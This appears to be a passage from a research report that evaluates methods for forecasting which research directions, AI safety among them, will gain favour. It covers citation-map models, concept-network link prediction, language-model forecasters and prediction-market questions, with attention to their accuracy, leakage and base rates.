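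Results varied by subject. Precision was 50.8% and recall 76.7% in the discipline that covers computer vision and language, where many AI safety papers would probably fall. Six of the nine broad fields met the benchmark. The worst field, which combined political science, law, economics and management, had a precision of 19.7% and a recall of 29.7%. AI governance research probably has more in common with that field than with computing.

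Much of the method's success depends on whether a topic is at its peak. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, 17.9% of those at their peak went on to grow exceptionally, compared with only 0.03% (4 of 13,150) of those more than five years past their peak.

Part of this gap comes from the definition, since growth is measured from the peak. A community that peaked six years before the forecast would have to double its old record share to qualify. The figures therefore show that older topics hardly ever double their record share, not how often they recover.

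A forecaster could also ignore the score and pick every community at its peak, which is close to a persistence forecast. In 2013 that rule would have found 82% of the communities that grew exceptionally, but only 17.9% of its picks would have been correct, for a critical success index of about 17%. The full method's index was above 25% for the same year, so the other three indicators do improve the forecast.

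### Where the tests are too generous

Klavans and colleagues set the number of positive forecasts at 1.5 times the number of communities that later grew exceptionally. A real forecaster would not know in advance how many communities would do so, and a wrong guess would lower either precision or recall. In most of their tests, they also left out communities with fewer than 20 papers. When they included these small communities, neither map reached the 25% benchmark in any year.

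The maps also cause a subtler problem. To assign papers from 2010 to communities on the second map, the algorithm used 69 million references and 39 million citations from later papers, which were not available in 2010. The researchers estimated that new citations would move fewer than 1% of papers to another community each year, but they did not measure how much using later citations affects the forecasts. It doesn't always make the forecasts look better. Only six of the top ten computing forecasts for 2014 were right on the second map, compared with eight on the first.

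Forecasts for 2013 and 2014 on the first map avoid this leakage, because the map already existed. But the researchers also used these forecasts to set the four weights. Fitting only four weights to about 160,000 cases leaves little room for overfitting. Still, every published test either uses later information or relies on the data used to set the weights.

The researchers also published forecasts from 2018 on the second map, which would meet both criteria. The top ten in computing included generative adversarial networks, few-shot learning and word embeddings. The researchers planned to score these forecasts once they had data through 2021.

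Two of the three researchers then worked on an improved version with funding from CSET. *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) contains 81 indicators for 20,747 communities and records which communities grew exceptionally over the three and four years after 2016. The accompanying paper, *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research* (2022), used probit regression to look for the best combination of indicators.

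Another refinement raised accuracy from 32.2 to 39.6, apparently on the critical success index. The refinement was to smooth the indicators over time and forecast 26 fields separately, using the best two of 123 indicators in each. Choosing from so many indicators makes it more likely that the chosen ones fit by chance. But the best indicators differed considerably between fields, which suggests that weights fitted to all of science may not suit AI safety.

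### The forecasts for AI

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to AI in a study of six large research funders. The team included all three creators of the original method. They merged four databases, one of them Chinese, and sorted 104.9 million documents into 126,915 research communities, which CSET calls clusters.

The team kept the original weights but replaced one indicator, the change in reference vitality, with the recency of the papers that cite a cluster. It then scored the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year and forecast exceptional growth for the top 2,000, or 3.6%.

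The team forecast exceptional growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for 161 of the 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI. That is 27%, a far higher share than for science as a whole. Among general AI clusters, "interpretable machine learning" ranked first and bias and fairness ranked fourth. "Adversarial neural networks" ranked fourth in computer vision.

Interpretability's first place in the forecast is very little evidence of forecasting skill, because it is one good pick out of 161 and a 2020 study of publication counts had already found strong growth in interpretability. Interpretability did overtake adversarial robustness at the main machine learning conferences in 2023, but the forecast did not predict that change. It also picked at least one cluster that probably contains robustness research, and did not indicate which would grow more. The interpretability cluster probably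 also contained a lot of explainable AI, which the conference dataset counts separately from safety.

The backtest is better evidence, and its results were weak. Rahkovsky and colleagues applied the method to three past periods between 2014 and 2019. The clustering algorithm has a random element, so they drew nine maps for each period. For AI clusters, the critical success index averaged 0.19, below the benchmark of 0.25, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. Most of this variation came from which papers the algorithm happened to group into AI clusters. For all of science, the index averaged 0.17 and ranged only from 0.16 to 0.19.

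If the number of positive forecasts equals the number of clusters that actually grow exceptionally, an index of 0.19 means that about 32% of the forecasts are correct, or 51 out of 161. At 0.08, about 24 would be correct, and at 0.43, about 97. Depending on its random start, the same method could therefore look nearly useless or very good.

### What happened after the forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a score for the 161 AI forecasts, or for the 2018 forecasts by Klavans and colleagues. Scoring the AI forecasts now would be hard because CSET redrew its map in August 2021. In 2022, CSET said that the safety clusters it had studied no longer existed in their earlier form, and it could only list the closest matches on the new map.

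CSET used the model in its public Map of Science. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the model's overall precision over time proved to be only about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten of the clusters it picked did not grow exceptionally.

That may be little better than picking clusters at random. In the historical data ETO used to build a replacement, just under 9% of clusters were in the exceptional-growth class. The comparison is rough because the clusters have changed since the original forecasts, but it suggests that the model had lost most of its advantage.

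| Forecasts | Precision | Recall | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm benchmark | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Every community at its peak, all fields, 2013 | 17.9% | 82% | 17% |
| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014 | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Klavans and colleagues, politics, law and economics, 2014 | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues, AI clusters, backtest | not reported | not reported | 19% (8–43%) |
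| CSET's model in public use, all fields | about 10% | not reported | not reported |

Some of the drop probably comes from the data. Rahkovsky and colleagues warned that citation links between their four databases were sparser than those in Scopus, which makes clusters less distinct and their growth harder to predict. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted publishing. Unlike in the original tests, CSET had to choose the number of positive forecasts without knowing how many clusters would succeed.

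ETO replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features, including publication trends, document types and collaboration between countries. ETO reports that the new model predicts far better on test data, but the test is easier than real forecasting. ETO set aside 20% of the clusters for testing and trained the network on the other 80% over the same years, 2015 to 2022. If a boom in language models made many related clusters grow at once, the network could learn about the boom from the training clusters and then appear to predict it in the test clusters.

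The clusters also date from 2025, so later information could affect all those test years. The network's forecasts for 2026 to 2028, which use data up to the end of 2025, will provide a cleaner test. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science reports positive forecasts for about 8% of clusters, or more than 7,000.

### Growth relative to all of science

Even an accurate forecast of exceptional growth would be of limited use to someone choosing between safety directions, because it measures a topic's share of all scientific papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, under a very broad definition. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, or about 33% a year, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing too.

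Growth of 33% a year is far above the 8% threshold, so an average safety direction could have qualified as exceptional just by keeping up with the field. A direction could even have qualified while its share of safety papers fell. This happened to interpretability in Silva's count, where its number of papers multiplied but its share shrank. A forecast of exceptional growth would have been correct for interpretability but would not have helped predict its falling share.

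A forecaster who expected all recent growth to continue would have picked about twelve times as many clusters as CSET's model did. CSET found 50,076 clusters whose recent growth averaged 8% or more a year over three years. Its model, which takes account of each cluster's peak, forecast exceptional growth for only 4,187.

### Why decline is harder to predict

The method predicts whether or not a community will grow exceptionally. Rahkovsky and colleagues label every other outcome "typical growth", whether the community grows by 7% a year, stays level or collapses, so a low score is not a forecast of decline.

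The data from Klavans and colleagues provide rough base rates, which are a useful starting point for judging whether a direction at its height will keep rising or an old one will return. Of the 10,663 communities whose share was at a record high in 2011, only 31% set a new record in 2012. Of the communities more than five years past their peak, 3.9% did. Both figures include tiny communities whose share can change by chance, and a community that falls slightly below its record has hardly lost favor.

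Forecasting a serious decline would require other evidence. A community shrinks when more researchers leave than join, and Klavans and colleagues had no indicator for either. They suggest looking at the ages of newcomers and of people who stop publishing.

Citation records also show growth more readily than loss of confidence. A growing community has many young papers, which the method counts directly. Papers lag behind a loss of confidence, and critical papers can even raise a topic's score because they are new and often cite recent work. Published criticisms of sparse autoencoders would have made that community look more vigorous if the method had recognized it as a community.

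### New, small and unindexed directions

Many safety directions are too small for this method. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its research clusters, ETO deletes any cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moves the articles to other clusters. The older model also needed at least 20 papers from the past 12 months. Control and emergent misalignment would probably not qualify, and sparse autoencoders might not either. Papers on such directions mostly end up in larger neighboring clusters, whose growth gives little information about the smaller directions.

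New directions are also at a disadvantage because, according to ETO's documentation, an article must be at least 1,000 days old to help define the clusters. ETO last drew the clusters in 2025, so articles published after about the end of 2022 were too new to count. ETO has therefore placed almost everything written since the release of ChatGPT in clusters defined by older research. It adds new articles roughly monthly but doesn't regularly create new clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues acknowledged that such a map may miss a line of research that grows very quickly within one to three years.

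Older safety research did not always form neat clusters either. Of the three safety topics CSET searched for in its map, robustness formed the clearest cluster. Its largest cluster had 4,406 papers, an estimated 96% of them relevant. Some interpretability research on language models fell in a general language-processing cluster, where only about 16% of papers were relevant. Another cluster mixed technical safety papers with philosophy, public opinion and books about the technological singularity.

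Reward learning, which includes learning from human feedback, appeared in three clusters that were mainly about robots. RLHF papers then multiplied as companies used the technique to build chatbots. A forecaster looking at these clusters might have predicted growth, but would have had little reason to expect it to come from language models. ETO later redrew its clusters using both citations and the similarity of titles and abstracts, as its *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes. This should help group papers that share a subject but don't yet cite each other.

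The Map of Science relies on published articles, preprints and conference papers, so, like the conference dataset, it probably leaves out most forum posts and research that companies keep private. The original score also rewards papers in top journals, so a direction whose researchers mostly write forum posts or preprints would get a lower score, even if it was growing quickly.

ETO also advises caution with data from the last year or two, because its sources take time to add new papers. Most safety papers at the main conferences are that recent, so the data are least reliable for the period when the field was most active. A method that tracks individual concepts instead of whole communities could at least start with fewer papers.

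## Can models that read papers predict where research goes next?

A phrase such as "sparse autoencoder" appears in a few abstracts long before there are enough papers to form a research community. Text-based models can therefore start forecasting earlier than models that use citations. Text-based models are good at predicting which concepts researchers will combine next, but much weaker at predicting how a topic's share of papers will change. In a 2026 test that included safety topics, the best forecast of changing shares was hardly better than extending the current trend.

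### The Science4Cast contest

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) represented AI research as a network of concepts. They used keyword software to extract phrases from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers posted on arXiv between 1992 and 2020, then removed phrases that were not concepts, which left 64,719 concepts. A link joins two concepts if they appear together in at least one title or abstract.

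The Science4Cast contest of 2021 gave participants the network as it stood at the end of 2017 and a million pairs of concepts that were not yet linked. Participants had to rank the pairs by how likely each was to gain a link by 2020. The organizers hid the names of the concepts, so the competing models could use only the structure of the network, not the text of the papers it was built from.

The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that later became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

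Most of the competing methods used hand-picked features, such as how many links each concept has, how fast that number is growing, and how many neighbors the two concepts share. A standard learning algorithm then set the weight of each feature. End-to-end methods instead learned useful patterns directly from the raw network. One of them turned each concept's position in the network into 128 numbers for every year and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on how those numbers changed.

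The best methods all used hand-chosen features and reached an AUC of up to 0.93. Krenn and colleagues found this surprising and did not settle on an explanation. A likely one is that popular concepts attract most of the new links. A formula that adds up the two concepts' existing links beat some of the learned models, so a model given those link counts already has much of the information it needs. An end-to-end model has to learn that the counts matter from data in which only 1–3% of pairs ever link.

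The gap was sometimes small. *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (Andrades and Ñanculef, 2022) describes an entry that learned from the part of the network around each pair of concepts. It scored 0.877, and the organizers' baseline, which used 15 hand-chosen features, scored 0.879. On an earlier period, Andrades and Ñanculef also tested pairs in which one concept had no links. Their model scored 0.775 on these pairs and the baseline scored 0.654, both lower than on the full set.

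Those pairs are the closest thing in the contest to a new safety direction, but even they are easier to predict than a real one would be. The list of concepts came from papers published up to 2020, so the 2017 network could include an unlinked concept that nobody had used yet and whose name a real forecaster in 2017 would not have known.

### From new pairs to highly cited ones

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would be highly cited. Their network contains 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics, with links drawn from 21 million papers. They also labeled each link with the citations of the papers that created it.

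They calculated 141 features for each unlinked pair, 41 about the network and 100 about citations. They then trained a neural network on pairs that had no link in 2016, to predict which would have at least 100 citations three years later. They tested it on 10 million pairs that were unlinked in 2019 and checked the results in 2022. The AUC was 0.948.

Much of that score comes from predicting whether two concepts will link at all. One feature, the overlap between the two concepts' neighbors, reached 0.888 alone. Gu and Krenn also tested the model only on pairs that did link, where it had to distinguish those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67, even though this test left out the pairs in between, which would be the hardest to classify.

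The model's top suggestion among all pairs still unlinked in January 2023 was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell". Gu and Krenn call this "a very high-risk bet".

### How a high score can hide false alarms

When success is rare, nearly all of a model's positive forecasts can be wrong even if its AUC is near 0.95, because AUC isn't the percentage of forecasts that are right. Gu and Krenn give enough detail to show this for a version of their model that predicts whether a pair will reach at least ten citations and has an AUC of 0.94. At one threshold, it flags 83% of the pairs that reach ten citations and 10% of those that don't.

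The average pair in their test received only 0.029 citations, so at most 0.29% of pairs can have reached ten. Suppose the true figure is 0.1%, or 1,000 pairs in a million:

| | Reach ten citations | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 830 | 99,900 | 100,730 |
| Not flagged | 170 | 899,100 | 899,270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.8% of the flagged pairs succeed, or about 120 false alarms for every correct forecast. The critical success index is also about 0.8%, far below the 25% benchmark from storm forecasting. If half of all pairs reached ten citations, about 89% of the pairs flagged by the same model at the same threshold would succeed. Its AUC would not change, because AUC does not depend on how common success is.

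The model is still useful for making a shortlist, since a flagged pair is about eight times as likely to succeed as a random one. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms. But a funder can't work out from the AUC alone how many false alarms to expect.

The score also depends on which negative examples the test includes. Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *FOS*, tested how well six models predicted links between research fields in art and business. The best AUC was 0.93 when the negative examples were random pairs of fields, but 0.64 when they were pairs that had appeared together in the past but not in the period being predicted. Most random pairs are easy to rule out because nobody would think of combining them. A funder usually chooses among directions that all look plausible, which is more like the harder test.

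### What a predicted link says about a direction

A predicted link is a forecast that at least one paper will mention both concepts in its title or abstract. It doesn't predict how many papers will follow or whether the combination will work, and Krenn and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure importance either. They mention predicting the fastest-growing links as an alternative task, which would be closer to forecasting favor, but the contest did not include it.

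Links are especially poor at showing decline, because a link stays in the network after researchers lose interest. Like paper counts, they don't separate criticism from enthusiasm. In early 2024, a model might have correctly predicted that "sparse autoencoder" and "linear probe" would soon appear in the same abstract, but that forecast would not have shown which method would do better.

Some predicted links between topics count as correct only because papers were given the wrong topic labels. Rezaee and colleagues list predictions that came true in 2025, including a link between "market intelligence" and "capital (architecture)". The two papers that fulfilled it were about mergers in the US capital market and hotels in a National Capital Region. Another success, linking "fake news" and "studio", came from a paper that used a program called Label Studio.

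### Clues in the wording, and topics without a name

How authors write about a topic may predict its prospects better than the concepts it appears with. In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics from Trends in their Rhetorical Framing*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to identify whether topics in 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 were presented as, for example, goals, methods or results. Topics presented as methods tended to be in an early phase of growth, while those presented as results tended to be in decline.

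Tracking a topic's role in abstracts is valuable because few other approaches give any warning of decline. RLHF's rise fits the pattern, since papers on it multiplied as it became a standard tool. But one case chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, and a topic's role in an abstract would not necessarily show that a method had started failing its tests.

A direction such as emergent misalignment can't be tracked by phrase until somebody names it. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2018) tried to get around this with AUGUR, a system that looks at how the relationships between existing research areas change over time. Certain changes tend to come before a new topic, so the system can detect that one is forming before the field recognizes it. Such a warning would identify a general area of research, not a specific idea. In 2024 it might have suggested that a new topic was forming around fine-tuning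 and alignment, but it could not have predicted the emergent misalignment finding.

### Forecasting a topic's share of papers

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a task much closer to forecasting favor. They used a language model to assign about 98,000 AI papers to one or more of 202 topics, including mechanistic interpretability, robustness to jailbreaks, RLHF and AI governance. The methods they tested had to use data from October 2023 to September 2024 to predict how much each topic's share of papers would change in the following year.

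They scored the forecasts by correlation, which measures how well the predicted changes line up with the real ones, and by R², which also takes the size of the errors into account. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast that gives every topic the true average change, and negative for anything worse.

| Basis of the forecast | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each topic's own monthly trend | 0.15 | 0.52 |
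| Authors' h-indexes (a measure of citation record) | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Authors' number of past papers | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Citations of the topic's papers so far | −2.37 | 0.61 |

The forecast with the best R² explained about 17% of the variation between topics. Extending each topic's trend (a persistence forecast) explained 15%. Citations had the highest correlation but predicted the size of the changes very badly, so they might help someone guess which topics will gain on others, but not by how much.

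Other methods may do better than these results, since Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on this task and no language models. The scores pool all 202 topics, so safety topics could have been easier or harder to predict than the rest. For the smallest topics, which had only a dozen or so papers a year, some of the measured change may be noise from the labeling. When a second language model relabeled 530 papers, its agreement with the first was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

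### Language models that may have seen the answers

Language models can draw on far more of the literature than a list of features can capture, but their training data may already include the outcome they are supposed to predict. *Test of Time* (2025) describes this problem as an overlap between a model's training data and the test, known as benchmark contamination or training-data leakage. The overlap can include exact copies, close variants or texts derived from the test material. Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for overlap directly. Instead, they commonly compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests the model was relying on memory.

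*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison with human experts. The task was to read descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Without extra training, leading models did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 pairs.

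They also gave 45 of the pairs to 25 experts in language processing, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while a system that combined the trained model with a search for related papers was right on 29 (64.4%). A difference of seven pairs is a small basis for a general claim. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

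The safeguards against leakage were fairly strong. At least one idea in every test pair was published after the model's cutoff, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. This suggests it wasn't simply favoring newer ideas, which would often be the right guess because papers usually report that their own method wins.

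*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reported a similar advantage in a different science. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that specially trained small models could match or beat leading ones at comparing ideas in language processing. This ability could help a funder choose between two projects. It is less useful for predicting whether a direction will grow, since growth also depends on money, people and fashion.

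### Predicting advances, ideas and careers

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked broader questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four approaches would lead to an advance after the model's cutoff, but only 49% of the time when predicting whether a described advance would happen at all. Always answering "no" would have scored 57% on the second task.

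The second result is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on the same kind of question about advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about in training. Answering correctly often depends on noticing a small change to the description of a real finding, so the questions may test attention to detail as much as foresight.

The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from how the test was designed. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any prediction after that date is too late. None of the models had training data from after August 2025, and newer ones may do better.

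In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read recent papers from one of 52 machine learning topics and list five ideas that researchers would pursue next. A language model then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched those ideas. In the best setup, at least one of the five ideas matched a paper 95% of the time.

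That figure partly reflects how vague the forecasts were. Qwen2.5, which produced it, made much broader forecasts than GPT-4.1, whose best figure was 76%. Among the forecasts that Li and colleagues rated for breadth, 21% of the narrowest group matched a later paper, compared with 41% of the broadest. Deciding what counts as a match is also subjective. In an earlier round of the project, eight people who compared ideas with papers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

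One of their examples comes from AI safety. In October 2024 a model predicted an automated search for jailbreaks that would plan its tactics over several turns of conversation. The judge accepted as a match a paper from that month whose system chose among seven known attacks, but rejected another whose system discovered its own strategies. Both papers were about automated jailbreaking, so someone asking only whether that direction would stay active might have counted both. Li and colleagues could not rule out that the models' training data included some of the later papers.

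*PreScience* includes a similar task, but it gives the model the key references of a real future paper and asks for the title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real paper, while copying one of the references at random scored 4.3. For three models, scores hardly changed between the month before the cutoff and the month after, so memory probably made little difference. However, the references are a large hint because they show which lines of work the paper will combine.

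Citations are hard to predict even when the model can read the finished paper. The best method in *PreScience* missed first-year citation counts by an average of 4.3, for papers that averaged fewer than six.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast citations, conference awards and researchers' future work. In some questions, a model sees a professor's papers from 2021 to 2024 and predicts which field the professor will work in next. Such predictions could be useful in AI safety, where a few mentors influence what many newcomers study. AI agents generally did better when they could take more steps, but the benefit of tools such as a programming environment varied by task. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answers, though they could still have remembered them from training.

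The 202 topics in *PreScience* include some on AI safety, Li and colleagues use a safety example, and Wen and colleagues compared their system with experts on five subjects, including alignment. But the main results of these tests combine safety with other subjects, so they don't show how well any method forecasts safety research in particular.

Li and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, in which models forecast research before the papers exist. The models could not have trained on the answers, but the results would take months or years to arrive. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms already work this way.

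## How well have prediction markets and forecasting platforms done?

One forecasting platform's pooled forecasts were 4% to 21% too high on three questions about how many papers would appear on AI safety and related topics. Few people have asked which safety direction will gain favor relative to the others, so hardly any such forecasts are on record.

### Prices and pooled forecasts

A prediction market sells contracts on a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a method beats its rivals by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 30 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to gain 20 cents by buying one. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until nobody sees enough profit to trade. If trading settles at 42 cents, the market's forecast is 42%. Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market, works this way with play money, as *A Manifold market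 leaked the AI extinction statement* explains. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform without trading. Each forecaster enters a probability or, if the question asks for a number, a probability distribution over possible values. The site combines these into a community prediction, roughly the median with extra weight on recent forecasts. It scores each forecaster once the outcome is known.

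A trader with good information can move a market price alone by betting heavily, while one forecaster among 80 on Metaculus barely moves the median. Market prices can therefore reflect private knowledge faster, but when few people trade, one stubborn trader can also push the price far in the wrong direction.

### The paper-count questions

The most direct evidence comes from a question Metaculus asked about several periods, *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*. An e-print here is a paper posted on arXiv. Metaculus asked the same question about other machine learning topics, which provides a useful comparison. BellardiaLemonus scored several of these questions in *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an essay for a Metaculus contest, and the last two rows of the table come from that essay.

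| Topic | Period | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Papers counted | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | 6 months | 287 | 239–339 | 260 | 10% |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | 1 year | 583 | 497–689 | 560 | 4% |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability | 2 years | 1,464 | 1,184–1,763 | 1,211 | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 months | 1,748 | 1,518–2,031 | 1,590 | 10% |
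| Reinforcement learning | 1 year | 4,031 | 3,805–4,269 | 3,375 | 19% |
| Few-shot learning | 6 months | 749 | 666–849 | 744 | 1% |
| Few-shot learning | 1 year | 1,787 | 1,579–1,978 | 1,671 | 7% |
| Few-shot learning | 2 years | 4,410 | 3,840–4,990 | 4,090 | 8% |
| Natural language processing | 1 year | 9,600 | 9,000–10,000 | about 8,000 | 20% |
| Multimodal learning | 1 year | 256 | 210–307 | 248 | 3% |

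The middle half is the range that forecasters thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. All three safety counts fell inside it, although the two-year count only just did.

These three successes are not independent. The six-month period began in December 2020, the one-year period in January 2021 and the two-year period in February 2021. The first two overlap by five months and the last two by eleven, so a single unexpected surge in 2021 would have affected every count. Forecasters could also see part of the answer before making their final forecasts. Metaculus accepted forecasts on the one-year question until two months into the year.

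All ten forecasts were too high. A shared overestimate of how fast the number of machine learning papers would grow could explain this. If so, the ten questions provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would. The forecasters were also overconfident on the one-year Metaculus question about reinforcement learning, where the count fell well below the middle half of the forecast distribution.

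Most of the crowd's error on the two-year safety question came from expecting too much growth. Its forecast of 1,464 papers implied that the second year would bring about 50% more papers than the first, but the actual increase was about 16%. These growth figures are rough because the two periods start a month apart. Assuming no growth and doubling the crowd's own one-year forecast would have been more accurate, giving 1,166 papers, only 4% below the actual count.

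Pooling the forecasts also helped less over two years. The pooled forecast's Metaculus peer score, which compares it with the other participants' forecasts, was 26.7 on the one-year question. On the two-year question, which had 31 forecasters, it was 0.3, so an average participant would have done nearly as well as the crowd.

### The forecast for 2026

A longer version of the question asks how many papers will appear from 2021 through 2026. The final median forecast was 7,121 papers, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 4,841 to 10,060. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts in February 2025 and is due to resolve the question on December 31, 2026.

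When the question closed, more than four of its six years had passed and anyone could have counted the papers so far, yet the forecast's 75th percentile was still more than twice its 25th. BellardiaLemonus had recorded a median of about 6,600 when only the six-month and one-year questions had resolved. The median then rose by only 8% over a period that included the release of ChatGPT, probably because many of the 79 forecasters never updated their predictions. A pooled forecast that closed recently can therefore consist largely of old predictions.

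A ten-year version of the question runs to February 2031. Its median is about 14,500, and the middle half of forecasts in one Metaculus snapshot ran from 8,374 to 23,400. The two long forecasts imply about 1,500 papers a year from early 2023 to the end of 2026, then about 1,800 a year until 2031. Growth would slow markedly, since the first rate is more than double the 2022 count but the second is only about a fifth higher than the first. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two questions.

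### What the count includes

The question counts any paper that matches "AI safety", "interpretability" or "explainability", and "AI safety" adds little to the total. BellardiaLemonus searched arXiv for that exact phrase and found 67 papers from 2000 to 2022. The three-term search returned 558 for 2021 alone. Even if all 67 had appeared in 2021, about 88% of that year's papers would have matched only the other two terms.

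The three-conference dataset would leave out many such papers because it counts explainability separately. A paper on AI control or red-teaming might use none of the three terms. The number of safety papers in the conference dataset rose by 55% from 2021 to 2022, while the Metaculus count grew by about 16%. The conference counts are small, but the two series clearly measured different things. The Metaculus questions are better evidence of how well people can forecast the interpretability and explainability literature than of how well they can forecast AI safety research.

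Total paper counts also don't show which research direction is gaining. The total could be 1,211 papers whether interpretability displaces explainability or the reverse. A forecaster can predict the total well by extending the trend for the whole literature, without any view on the research in it.

Forecasts of the number of papers in two fields can be combined to predict their relative size. In the one-year questions, forecasters expected 14.5 papers on safety, interpretability or explainability for every 100 on reinforcement learning. The actual ratio was 16.6 per 100, so the forecast ratio was 13% too low, although the safety forecast was off by only 4%. For the period from 2021 to the end of 2026, forecasters expected about 35,600 papers on reinforcement learning, according to Metaculus. Combined with the forecast of 7,121 safety, interpretability or explainability papers, that gives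 20 per 100, about a fifth higher than the 2021 ratio. Another 13% error would be more than half as large as that predicted gain.

A few Manifold markets forecast shares directly. *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems from the 200 Concrete Open* uses a list of interpretability problems that Nanda published in 2022, divided into categories such as toy language models and training dynamics. It pays out according to each category's share of the solved problems, so one category can gain only if others lose. *Will interpretability be commonplace in physics papers relying on machine learning* is about whether at least 80% of physics papers that rely on machine learning will use interpretable methods or devote a paragraph and a figure to explanation. Either format would work for safety directions, given a fixed list of categories and a fixed set of papers.

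### Markets on particular directions

Such questions are rare. In *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that nearly all alignment-related markets were about when AI would reach certain abilities. Wentworth wanted forecasts that would help with daily research decisions, such as forecasts of which recent interpretability papers would still seem correct and valuable in a year or two. In the comments, Wentworth argued that the current problem was a lack of relevant questions and that the quality of the answers might become a problem later. A Manifold employee agreed and added that good questions often require deep knowledge of the subject.

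One commenter, tailcalled, then opened markets on several research programs. Wentworth had suggested ranking the programs by importance, but tailcalled thought Manifold's formats did not allow this and could open only five markets for free. In one market, *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, traders bet on whether tailcalled would think the program had achieved something important by October 2026. An early price was 27%. The program studies whether different kinds of minds converge on the same simple concepts. It is Wentworth's own program, and tailcalled planned to ask Wentworth, among others, for advice on how to resolve the market.

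The largest market on a safety program was Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, with 163 traders. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI smarter than people. The market was due to close in 2027 but would resolve NO if the team dissolved first. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market resolved that month.

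We can learn little about the research from that result. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing resources it then had, but the team never received them, according to people familiar with its work. A trader who bet NO might have judged the research problem too hard or expected OpenAI to put products first, and the payout was the same in both cases.

Forecasters have asked more specific questions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's internal state into readable features. The interpretability researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that an Anthropic paper on SAEs might do and gave each a probability. Three happened. Manifold then hosted a market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, with a deadline of May 2025. It had 18 traders and resolved NO.

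This market was a poor test of whether SAEs would lose favor, because they could have made considerable progress and still fallen short of a YES. A YES required five of the seven remaining accomplishments. Casper had given each of those seven a probability of 5% to 25%, for an expected total of one, though those figures were for a single paper and the market allowed the whole field a year.

Nanda posed a more relevant question in 2024: whether SAEs or a similar method would beat standard alternatives on a practical task within the next year. At one point the forecast stood at 63%. The later negative results in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* could not settle the question alone, since success on a task other than probing might have been enough. Still, the forecast shows that participants thought success more likely than not, only months before DeepMind's interpretability team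 gave SAEs a lower priority.

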